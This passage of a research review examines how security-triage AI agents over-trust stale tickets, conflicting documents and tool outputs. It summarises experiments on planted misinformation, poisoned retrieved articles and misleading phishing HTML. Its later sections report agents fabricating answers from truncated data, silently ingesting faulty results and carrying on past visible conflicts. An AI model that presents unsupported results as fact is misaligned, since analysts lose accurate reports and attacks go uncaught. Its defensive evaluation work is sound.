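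Some malicious files may stay clean in VirusTotal because few of its users encounter them. Li and colleagues looked up a random sample of 80,000 hashes that companies had shared as malicious on a Facebook platform. About half of these files were on record in VirusTotal with no detections. The companies could have reported some harmless files, but these were unlikely to be common legitimate programs, because only about 0.1% of the feed's hashes matched databases of known software. Li and colleagues suggest that many were threats aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions. If so, a clean result would be least reliable for attacks on one company or platform.

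In a supply-chain attack, intruders tamper with a product before the vendor ships it, and customers who trust the vendor install the malicious version as ordinary software. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the March 2023 compromise of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. Vuksan is an executive at a security vendor, with a commercial interest in the question. The compromise would be a documented case of over-trust only if records from the time showed that someone dismissed a real alert because of a clean lookup or a valid signature.

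A digital signature shows that someone with the vendor's signing key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If intruders tamper with the software before the vendor signs it, the malicious version has a valid signature too. The signature helps rule out a forged copy, but it hardly distinguishes a tampered release from a sound one, so its likelihood ratio for that comparison is close to 1. If the logs show a signed phone application running unexpected commands, the signature is a poor reason to close the alert.

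### Knowledge that no database holds

Reputation feeds are the easiest enrichment to study, because researchers can collect them from outside and compare them. Change tickets and asset notes are internal to a company, so most of what is known about their shortcomings comes from people who have worked in a SOC. At the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues tested their agent, analysts relied on unwritten operational knowledge gained from experience, which the researchers saw as an obstacle to standardizing the work.

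For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked regular shifts as entry-level analysts in a university SOC for about fourteen months and kept field notes. They found that triage combined formal procedures with local knowledge of the organization's systems, users and recurring alerts. Most of the analysts were students who stayed for one or two years, so much of this knowledge presumably leaves with them.

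Analysts in the study also reached the same verdict in different ways. Some looked up every outside address before they opened the internal logs. Others identified the machine first and skipped the lookups if the traffic had an ordinary explanation, such as a routine update service. The agent could make the same lookups, but it had no experience of the organization. Analysts could edit its instructions, and some added their own investigation routines. Written instructions can preserve a routine, but they become stale if nobody maintains them.

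Missing local knowledge can lead an agent to wrongly escalate or close an alert. In the backup example, the infrastructure team might know that the transfer was legitimate even though it didn't match the ticket. An agent with only the expired ticket to go on would reasonably but needlessly escalate the alert. Or an analyst might remember that the team had retired the backup account in May, while the asset inventory still listed it as active. An agent that trusted the inventory could then close the alert on an account that should not have been in use.

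The fieldwork shows that analysts depend on such knowledge, at least at a university, but it doesn't provide a rate of undocumented changes. The error rates of public blocklists can't be used instead, because tickets go out of date for different reasons. A SOC could make its own estimate from a random sample of alerts closed because of a ticket. Analysts would compare the approved dates, accounts and destinations with the logs, and ask the system's owner about any mismatch. The share of tickets that didn't cover the logged activity would be a first estimate of q, the chance that a note doesn't apply. This estimate would probably be too low for the alerts that matter most, because intruders can choose activity that resembles approved work.

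## Experiments with conflicting documents and with text set against raw data

Since at least 2021, researchers have studied how language models respond to incorrect information, usually by giving a model a false document and checking how its answer changes. Error rates for feeds and tickets don't measure that response.

The early work is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and looked at how a model's answers changed. In 2024, Xie and colleagues studied how models respond to conflicting retrieved evidence. *ClashEval*, from the same year, measured whether models follow their memory or outside evidence when the two conflict, and how this depends on the quality of the evidence. Chen and colleagues cite all three as showing that conflict changes what models answer. Yang and colleagues criticize tests based on swapped names because the rest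 of the passage stays the same and the contradiction is shallow. An outdated change ticket is harder to catch than a swapped name because everything in it may once have been true.

### False passages against a model's memory

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test with four kinds of false passage. They took 2,250 questions in equal parts from three datasets, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER. HotpotQA's questions require several facts, those in Natural Questions require one, and FEVER's ask whether a claim is true. Each question came once with its original passage and once with a corrupted one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, wrote the corrupted passages by swapping a name, introducing a logical contradiction, shifting a date or adding distracting evidence. The researchers checked 200 corrupted passages by hand and found a valid conflict in 92% of them.

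The same model then answered the questions under different prompts. The standard RAG prompt supplied the passage and asked for an answer based on it. A conflict-aware prompt told the model to rely on the passage if it was consistent with well-established facts, and otherwise to prefer the more reliable information. The most elaborate prompt, called context-driven decomposition, had the model write out five steps:

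1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. If they conflict, isolate the premises responsible and judge whether they violate established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

Accuracy on the corrupted passages, in percent, was as follows:

| Prompt | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting evidence | Average |
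|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Conflict-aware | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The conflict-aware instruction alone gained 10.5 points over standard RAG, compared with 15.1 for decomposition. Accuracy clearly improved only on swapped names and logical contradictions, where the falsehood is a single claim that the model can isolate. On shifted dates, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.3%, which is not a clear gain because each figure has a margin of error of almost four points.

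Of the four corruptions, a shifted date is the most like stale context, so prompts that work well on false passages in general may do little about an expired ticket. One possible reason is that a model can know who won a prize without being sure of the year, in which case step 2 gives it nothing to compare with the passage. A triage agent has an advantage here because its prompt contains both the end of the ticket's window and the date of the transfer.

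With no passage, the model answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 63.0% with corrupted passages, so even those passages helped more than they hurt. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of them changed one premise and left other evidence for the answer intact. The model did not necessarily accept the false claim in the 37% of cases it got wrong with corrupted passages, because a wrong answer can have other causes. The adoption rate, the share of cases in which a model carries planted false content into its final answer, would measure the harm more directly than accuracy does.

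Decomposition also lowered accuracy on the original, correct passages, from 84.9% with the standard prompt to 67.2%. That 17.7-point loss is larger than the 15.1-point gain on bad passages, so decomposition gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 54% of the passages are bad. If a mistake on a bad passage did ten times as much harm as a mistake on a good one, the break-even point would be about 10%. Pham Van and Tran object to fixed rules because of this pattern.

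Chen and colleagues tested using decomposition only where it seemed necessary. They had the model score how strongly each passage contradicted its remembered answer, and ran the five steps only on the 30% of items that scored above a cutoff. Accuracy on corrupted passages was 68.5%, about one point higher than choosing 30% of items at random would have given. They chose the cutoff by looking at 100 items and tried no other cutoffs, so a better one may exist.

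Longer answers alone don't explain the gain. When the five steps contained only busywork, such as restating the question and listing the names in it, accuracy fell to 40.1%, although some of that drop may reflect answers in the wrong format. Without the step that isolates the conflicting premise, accuracy was 65.1%. Three Claude models from 2025 and 2026 gained only 2.2 to 4.6 points from decomposition, and corrupting their written steps barely changed their answers. They scored 76% to 79% with the standard prompt, perhaps because passages written by Gemini were less misleading to other models.

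In a deliberately extreme test, Chen and colleagues gave the model 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, with the most common misconception as its only context. The model answered 15.0% correctly under the standard prompt, the lowest score in the study, and 62.0% with decomposition.

The other 85% is an upper bound on how often the model complied with the false context, because it can include hedges, refusals and unrelated mistakes. The model would probably comply less often with ordinary retrieval, which often returns several documents, some of which may contradict the misconception. The prompt asked for an answer based on the context, so a model that repeated the misconception was following its instructions. The experiment did not include a run without context, which would have shown how many of these questions the model got wrong anyway.

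Step 4 is the main obstacle to using decomposition in triage. It checks whether a claim violates established history or science, which can't show whether a company's backup migration slipped by three weeks. An agent would have to compare the ticket with the log instead, so experiments that include both conflicting sources in the prompt are more relevant.

### Documents that contradict each other

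Yang and colleagues built ContextConflict, a September 2026 dataset, to test such inter-context conflicts. Of its 5,781 items, 3,030 ask for a balanced summary of differing accounts. The other 2,751 fall into three types, and each has one correct answer that the model must find despite contradictory evidence.

In a temporal conflict, each statement was true as of its date. One item asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. One document describes his time at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated December 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University. The model has to count back 14 years from 2038 to 2024 and conclude that he was at Macquarie in 2030.

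In a misinformation conflict, some of the evidence is false. One item asks whether a diabetes drug reduces established lung fibrosis in mice, and gives one true statement and two false ones written in the same scientific style. In an inferential conflict, the contradiction appears only when the model reasons from several pieces of evidence. Some of these items are medical cases with two explanations of the same symptoms and test results. The explanations lead to different diagnoses, and one contains a faulty step.

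The table shows accuracy, in percent, for six of the seven models tested:

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5 | 51.4 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |

The temporal conflicts are the items most like an expired ticket, and even the best model got about a third of them wrong, although the researchers had attached explicit timestamps to many of the statements. A real asset note may have no date, which would leave the model no way to calculate its age. GPT-5's lead on misinformation may be partly an artifact, because GPT-5 also wrote some of the false evidence.

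The medical items resemble triage in a different way, because an agent with a ticket and a log also has two explanations of the same events and has to find the faulty step in one of them. No model reached 45% on inferential conflicts, and the strongest models were only about six points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, so model strength helped much less than it did on temporal conflicts.

The accuracy figures don't show whether implicit conflicts are harder than explicit ones, because Yang and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for explicit and implicit items of the same type. Implicit conflicts might be expected to be harder, since they take more reasoning to detect. Yet the stronger models did best on temporal conflicts, nearly all of which are implicit, compared with 37.1% of the misinformation conflicts and 25.4% of the inferential ones. This may be because dates give a model a usable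 rule for choosing between statements, while nothing in the prompt shows which claim about the drug is false.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell conflicting prompts from consistent ones using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It did well on most types of conflict and on opposing opinions that directly affirm or deny the same claim, but was close to chance on news articles that disagreed only through their choice of facts and framing. Llama could therefore register many conflicts internally without resolving them, and may not have registered subtler ones at all. However, the researchers made the consistent prompts by removing evidence from the conflicting ones, so the classifier could have relied partly on prompt length.

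Yang and colleagues also found that models favor the evidence that comes first. They measured this on the summary tasks by estimating how much each document raised the probability of the model's summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. In items about different people with the same name, the first document supplied 69.0% of the total for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 34% under an even split. After the researchers shuffled the order, whichever document came first still supplied 59.0%, so the cause was position rather than content. All seven models favored the first document to some degree.

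An experiment on the items with one correct answer suggests a link between lopsided summaries and wrong answers. When the researchers shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations toward the average of those that each document produced alone, its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The same change raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, only from 63.2% to 64.1%. Position may therefore explain many of a weak model's errors on these conflicts but few of a stronger model's.

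In triage, a model might give more weight to whichever source comes first in the prompt, the change ticket or the logs. Running the same alerts in both orders would show whether any verdicts change, without the need to inspect activations.

### Text against images and charts

The evidence in ContextConflict is all text, mostly statements rather than recorded events. Experiments that set text against an image or a chart are closer to the contrast between a ticket and a log, because the text states one answer and the model has to work out the other from the image or chart.

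Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) described "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*. They tested ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, math problems and web pages. For most of the questions, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. When a model gave different answers from the image alone and the text alone, the researchers counted how often it chose each when given both.

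The table gives the percentage of such choices that went to the false text, for five of the models:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Math | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

"Blind faith" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B but not Claude Sonnet. Scale helped somewhat within the LLaVA family, where the figure for photographs fell from 85.5% with 7 billion parameters to 67.6% with 34 billion. Instructions helped little; telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%. At least one model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more often when the text came before the image, which is consistent with the preference for early evidence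 in ContextConflict.

The web-page test is a security task in which the model had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, a step in detecting phishing. Phishing sites can put misleading brand names in the HTML to evade detection, and Deng and colleagues simulated this. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4% for Molmo-7B, an open model, but did not fall for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. The planted names resemble the misleading job names that an intruder can leave in a log, but a log seldom shows that a transfer was theft, while the screenshot shows the brand directly.

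A model may strongly prefer text because it gives text too much weight or because the text is clearer to it than the image. Barua and colleagues separated these explanations in October 2026, using four small open models and 2,765 conflicts, most of them with passages from the earlier study. They blurred the images to six degrees and replaced growing shares of the words in the text with random ones, which gave 36 versions of each conflict. For each version, they measured the odds a model gave to the text's answer over the image's when it had both sources, each source alone, and neither.

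They then fitted a formula to the results:

log odds with both sources = prior log odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

This is Bayes' rule written with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and with a weight on each source. The evidence from a source is how far it moves the log odds on its own, positive if it favors the text's answer and negative if it favors the image's. An observer who treats the two sources as independent and combines them correctly gives each a weight of 1.

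The researchers estimated the weights from cases with at most one degraded source and used them to predict cases with two. Averaged over the datasets, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse. The models therefore blended the two sources, shifting gradually toward the one that was easier to read.

With undamaged inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, which accounts for much of the apparent preference for text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was biased toward text, giving it 1.06 to 1.45 times the weight of images, depending on the dataset, while Qwen3.5-4B was biased toward images, giving text only 0.56 to 0.68 times their weight.

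A model can thus follow the text even when it gives text less weight than images. For Qwen3.5-4B on pictures of real-world scenes, the average text shifted the odds toward its answer by a factor of about 118, and the average image shifted them toward the image's answer by a factor of about 5. With the fitted weights of 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, the formula gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the text's answer. With both weights at 1, the odds would be about 20 to 1.

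This doesn't rule out over-trust, because Barua and colleagues measured the strength of each source by its effect on the model. The texts in these conflicts often supported a false answer but still influenced the models strongly. If a stale ticket, read on its own, shifts an agent strongly toward "benign," the formula counts the ticket as strong evidence and finds no bias. How much influence the ticket should have depends on how often such tickets are wrong, which the formula doesn't take into account.

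Ghosh, Gupta and Wang found in *Which Source Wins?* (August 2026) that the pattern can also reverse with the task. They paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different answer to the same question. In a separate test, they showed models a picture of one arithmetic problem alongside the text of another. They gradually made one source harder to read, left the other clean, and measured how far a model's preference moved toward the clean source.

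On arithmetic, degrading the text shifted five of six open models more than degrading the image did. On charts, degrading the chart shifted all six more than degrading the text did. The reversal persisted after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy on its own. It also persisted when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, so it didn't depend on bars and axes.

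Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly followed the chart. When the chart was lightly blurred and the report was clean, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 14.4%. Both followed the report far more often once the chart became hard to read. On arithmetic with both sources clean, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in 60% to 66% of the answers that matched either source.

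These chart results count against the idea that models generally favor text, and against the idea that they follow a note because it states its conclusion. The reports gave their figures outright, while the model had to find the right value in the chart, yet both commercial models still chose the chart. The design may have favored the chart, however, because the questions come from a benchmark about charts and the prompt specified that the two sources conflicted and that neither had priority.

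The findings of Barua and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues are easier to reconcile. In the formula, a change in the strength of the evidence can reverse a model's preference between tasks, even if its weights stay the same. The chart study didn't estimate the strength of the evidence and the weights separately, so it can't show whether this caused the reversal.

### What carries over to triage

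An agent doesn't have to interpret pixels to read log lines, so logs avoid one disadvantage that images have in these experiments. But the agent still has to combine the account, address, destination and time to infer whether the logs indicate theft.

The biggest difference is legibility. Ghosh and colleagues point out that blurring a source makes it harder to read without making it less correct. An expired ticket is perfectly readable but no longer applies, so a model that discounts blurred charts and garbled sentences could still give it full weight. Barua and colleagues came closer to this case in one variation, which kept the text fluent but made it vaguer. A brand name went from "clearly visible" to "faintly visible" and finally disappeared, and the weights they had already fitted still predicted the models' choices. This suggests that an agent would discount a vague ticket, but it gives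 no reason to expect the agent to discount a firmly worded ticket whose window has closed, unless the agent compares the dates.

Most of these tasks also require the model to choose a short factual answer, such as a name or a number, whereas a triage agent can escalate when it can't tell which source is right. It may therefore reach a good verdict on a conflict that it would have gotten wrong as a quiz question. But its prompt is less helpful because it doesn't mention the conflict. The agent has to notice a mismatched date or destination among other events and lookups that may all be in order.

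Most of the models tested are also at least a generation old. Stronger models generally did better in these studies, so current ones should catch more contradictions between dates or destinations in the same prompt. But the leading models differed little on inferential conflicts, so newer models may not improve as much on cases that require a longer chain of reasoning.

A closer test would describe the same transfer to a model in log lines in one version and in a plain sentence in the other, each with a ticket that contradicts it. The facts would be identical, so if the model closed more alerts in the log version, the form of the evidence would be the cause. Swapping the order of the ticket and the log would measure the effect of position, and moving the end of the approval window would show whether the model used the dates. The test would still supply all the evidence in advance, whereas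 a triage agent also decides what to look up and whether to believe what a tool returns.

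## Experiments with agents whose tools return wrong results

In the experiments on conflicting documents, researchers chose everything the model read. A triage agent chooses its own queries, so if a change ticket looks odd, it can check a second source. This could protect it from wrong results, but choosing queries could also do harm if the agent accepts a result just because its own query returned it.

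Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, named one form of the problem the tool-memory conflict, in which a tool's output contradicts what the model learned in training. They had GPT-4o and other models of that period answer the same questions once from memory and once with tools, and compared the answers. Later studies plant errors in the tool's output so that researchers can trace a wrong answer back to the tool.

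### Planted errors in three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026; not the ContextConflict team) reports tests of 14 models with three tools. In each case, the researchers altered only the part of the tool's output that affected the answer.

The search task had 418 factual questions. For each query the agent wrote, it received up to five web results that another model had rewritten to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. For a question asking who the German chancellor is, a plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Another was an invented name, "Teslan Fengrave", and a third was "11", the correct answer to an unrelated question. Some of the plausible answers had once been correct, so they are the closest of these errors to stale context.

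The second tool was a sub-agent, another model that reads a document on request. The agent had to summarize three papers or novels, and the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each without the source text. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim without changing the rest. One altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

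The third tool, a code executor, runs programs the agent writes. On 300 arithmetic problems, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for small errors and between 2.01 and 101 for large ones.

For each tool, they measured the adoption rate and the override rate, which is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the false content. An item qualified if the model got it right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent:

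| Tool | False content | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent | Replaced claim | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | Added claim | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor | Small error | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code executor | Large error | 24.5 | 22.7 |

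The override rate is the better measure of over-trust because it covers cases where the model can answer correctly without the tool. The model then has evidence against the false result, and adopting that result means giving the tool more weight than the evidence. When a model can't name an office holder on its own, it has little basis for rejecting a plausible name from a search.

An override can still be reasonable. A model should often prefer a search result to its memory, because facts such as who holds an office can change. Such changes don't explain most of the overrides in search, because the override rate was 53.9% on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after processing the altered results. But the researchers had also removed the correct answer from those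 results, so a model might have been choosing between its memory and several pages that gave the same answer. Deferring to a code executor over a small discrepancy is also sensible, because code executors almost never make arithmetic errors.

Large errors should be easier to catch, since a rough estimate is enough to reject a product that is ten times too big, but the models still adopted them on 22.7% of the problems they could solve alone. A change ticket is far less reliable than a code executor, so trusting one as readily would be a worse mistake in triage.

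Agents were more likely to accept wrong results that were plausible. In search, they adopted plausible answers 68.0% of the time and unrelated ones 12.6% of the time. With small arithmetic errors, the override rate was 50.9% when the sign was right and 15.5% when it was reversed. An expired ticket is among the more plausible wrong results because it is a real ticket, in the usual format, about the right account.

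Being able to rerun the tools didn't help the agents much, partly because of how the experiments were designed. Nearly every model ran the code executor more often when its output was wrong, which suggests that some of them detected a problem. Some models' reasoning included doubts before they gave the wrong answer. But the researchers applied the same factor to every run of a problem, returned the same summary however often the agent asked for it, and rewrote the results of new searches too, so the agents had no independent source to check against. A triage agent often has an independent source, such as a second log store, and may do better if it uses it.

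Resistance to errors from one tool didn't predict resistance to errors from another. Muse Glimmer 30B had an override rate of 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with search. When Qwen3-30B reasoned before answering, its override rate fell from 75.2% to 38.5% with search but rose slightly, from 21.5% to 24.0%, with the sub-agent. A SOC that has tested its agent with false reputation lookups therefore can't assume the agent will handle false tickets equally well.

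Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on four stronger ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted plausible errors in 48.9% to 59.3% of cases, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise because each is based on a few dozen questions, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from about 14% to 55%. All four models predate the strongest ones now available. Still, the results give no reason to think the problem was confined to small models.

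### Summaries that hide their sources

The sub-agent resembles a common triage setup in which one model or service condenses the tickets, asset notes and past cases into a short enrichment summary, and another model decides on the alert. If the summary of the backup ticket reads "approved backup migration for this account", the deciding model can't see that the approval lapsed on 12 May or that the ticket lists a different destination. It could still compare the summary with the transfer log, but the summary omits the details that would expose the mismatch.

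Agents were most likely to repeat a false claim when they knew least about the document. When a claim was replaced with a false one, they repeated the false one 24.0% of the time for well-known papers, 40.8% for novels and 55.4% for papers published after the models' training. Company records are like the last group, since a model can't have learned a ticket's contents in training. Even the 55.4% may understate how many false claims the agents believed, because an agent can leave a claim it believes out of its summary to save space.

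In a test on long documents, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about 60 texts. They received a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences instead of each text. With accurate reports, they answered 99.2% of questions correctly. The researchers then replaced the decisive sentence in each report with one that supported a wrong option, and the models chose that option in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was 91.9%.

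These are the highest rates in the study, but they are weak evidence of over-trust. Without a report, the models answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, and guessing would have given 25%, so some of the answers counted as known were probably lucky guesses. An agent that can't see the text and remembers little of it has almost nothing to check the report against. The result is better evidence about system design, because when the model giving the verdict sees only a summary, an error in that summary passes into the verdict almost unchecked.

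Errors also compound when an agent combines tools. In one set of 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved over 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results. When both results contained errors, they solved 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a search did.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that false content comes from a tool. They gave six models plausible errors in three ways: as a tool's output, as something the user had found, or under a heading that read "Context". Adoption rates, in percent, were as follows:

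| Task | Tool | User | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Arithmetic | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

For facts and summaries, the source made little difference, except that the rate was higher for search results under the context heading. In arithmetic, the models almost always ignored a wrong number from the user and worked out the answer themselves, but they often accepted one from the code executor. The prompts may explain part of this gap, because the version with the tool included an instruction to use it. A triage agent might likewise question a risk score that an analyst typed into a note but accept the same score from a scoring tool, so a test with pasted-in notes could miss the problem.

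### Incomplete data and silent ingestion

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied ordinary tool faults, such as locked databases, timeouts and incomplete results, rather than planted falsehoods. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Each task had a known answer and a second way to reach it. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents found the correct answer in 45.6% and gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The other 37.1% were "honest failures", in which the agents either reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result at all.

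The outcome depended heavily on the kind of fault. The table shows five of the nine, in percent of runs:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

In one truncated-data run, the tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication, although the agent correctly added the rows it received. A faithfulness check would confirm that the sum matched those rows but could miss that "all rows" was false.

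The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of truncated data, because in nearly a third of those runs the agent never made the affected call or the fault left the output unchanged. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but its rate was 27.2% in runs with truncated data.

The researchers use the term silent ingestion for cases where the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. When data was truncated or malformed, the agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault occurred. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This is evidence against the explanation that agents invent answers under pressure after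 repeated failures.

The retry counts alone are inconclusive, because different faults prompt different numbers of retries. A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. When the tool returned a denial instead of partial data, the fabrication rate fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model.

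Real tools also return incomplete data without warning. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports an audit of an agent's access to 15 scientific databases. It confirmed 91 silent failures, in which a call appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading results, and nothing disclosed the problem. Missing data or fields were the most common type. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. Singh and colleagues looked for failures where the documentation hinted at them, so their count doesn't show how common such failures are.

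They illustrate the idea with an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then calls "the records". The same could happen with the backup alert if the agent searches 10,000 connection records for another machine that contacted the outside host. If the alert were an attack, a complete search would have a 90% chance of finding such a contact, so an empty result would lower the probability of attack from 51% to about 9%. If the tool returns only the first tenth of the records, and the contact is equally likely to be anywhere in the full set, that chance drops to 9%, and an empty result leaves the probability of attack just under 50%. An agent that took the results as complete would be far too confident that the alert was benign.

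The raw evidence can be incomplete even when every ticket and asset note is correct. The basic setup that Canale describes sends the model at most 25 of the events behind an alert, so the model sees only part of any longer sequence. An agent that trusted those events over a ticket could also be wrong, if the missing events showed that the ticket was right.

### When the agent has evidence against the claim

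In the search and arithmetic tests, the only evidence against the false result was the model's own knowledge, so these were context-memory conflicts. In the fault experiments, the missing data was elsewhere in the system, and the agent had to suspect a problem before it would look. A triage agent with the backup ticket also has the log of the transfer, which is better evidence than memory. But if it overlooks the mismatch between the ticket and the log, it has no memory of the event to fall back on. The adoption and override rates therefore do not estimate how often a triage agent would wrongly close an alert, and that rate could be higher or lower.

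*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a closer case. A user asks an agent to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata lists the year as 2024, but the registry lists 2025. The agent reads both, so the contradiction is in its prompt. The agent passes only if it withholds the briefing and either refuses or asks for clarification.

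Each task in the benchmark has a matching version without the problem, which the agent should complete, so an agent can't score well by always refusing. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. On average, the 17 models handled both versions correctly in 28% of pairs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 40%. The models usually completed the version without a conflict but failed to stop when there was one. In the three categories where the problem appears only while the agent is working, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool result had revealed the problem.

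The scoring is strict, because an agent that writes the briefing fails even if it mentions the discrepancy. Some users would be happy with such a briefing. But the equivalent in triage would be closing the backup alert with a note that the dates don't match, which would still be wrong if the transfer was theft. The category also has only a few dozen pairs, and in some of them a tool conflicts with the user's request, which is less like a ticket conflicting with a log.

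In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave agents working on security problems retrieved articles that contained a false technical claim. The agents almost never adopted claims that they could check against the files in front of them. They almost always adopted claims that they could check neither there nor against their own knowledge, and none took the extra steps needed to check these. Results were mixed for claims that could be refuted only from the model's own knowledge, and a newer Claude model rejected some that an older one had accepted.

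The study is small, with 11 exercises, 11 real software vulnerabilities and a single agent setup. The researchers also grouped the claims partly by the observed pattern of adoption, at least for the real vulnerabilities, so the groups look more distinct than they would in an independent test. The newer Claude model rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities but accepted seven of eight about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training, and this comparison doesn't depend on the grouping.

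Agents in this study rejected claims they could check locally, but agents in AgentAbstain carried on despite visible conflicts. One possible reason is that a program's source code is conclusive evidence of what the program does, while a registry entry and a file's metadata have similar authority. The agent in the briefing task could also finish its work without resolving the conflict. Triage partly resembles both cases. The log is better evidence than the ticket of where the data went, but an agent can close the alert without comparing them.

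In the backup case, the agent can check the ticket's dates and destination against the log, but it can't tell from the prompt whether the outside host is still clean or whether the infrastructure team postponed the migration. If the pattern Park and colleagues found holds in triage, notes that give no date, account or destination to check against the log will be the most misleading.

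## Tests of language models on alert triage

In triage tests, researchers know which alerts belong to attacks, so they can count how many of those a model wrongly closes. Most of these tests vary the model or how it investigates, but not the context added to each alert. They therefore show how often models close alerts from real attacks, but rarely whether misleading context was the reason.

### Attack alerts closed after empty searches

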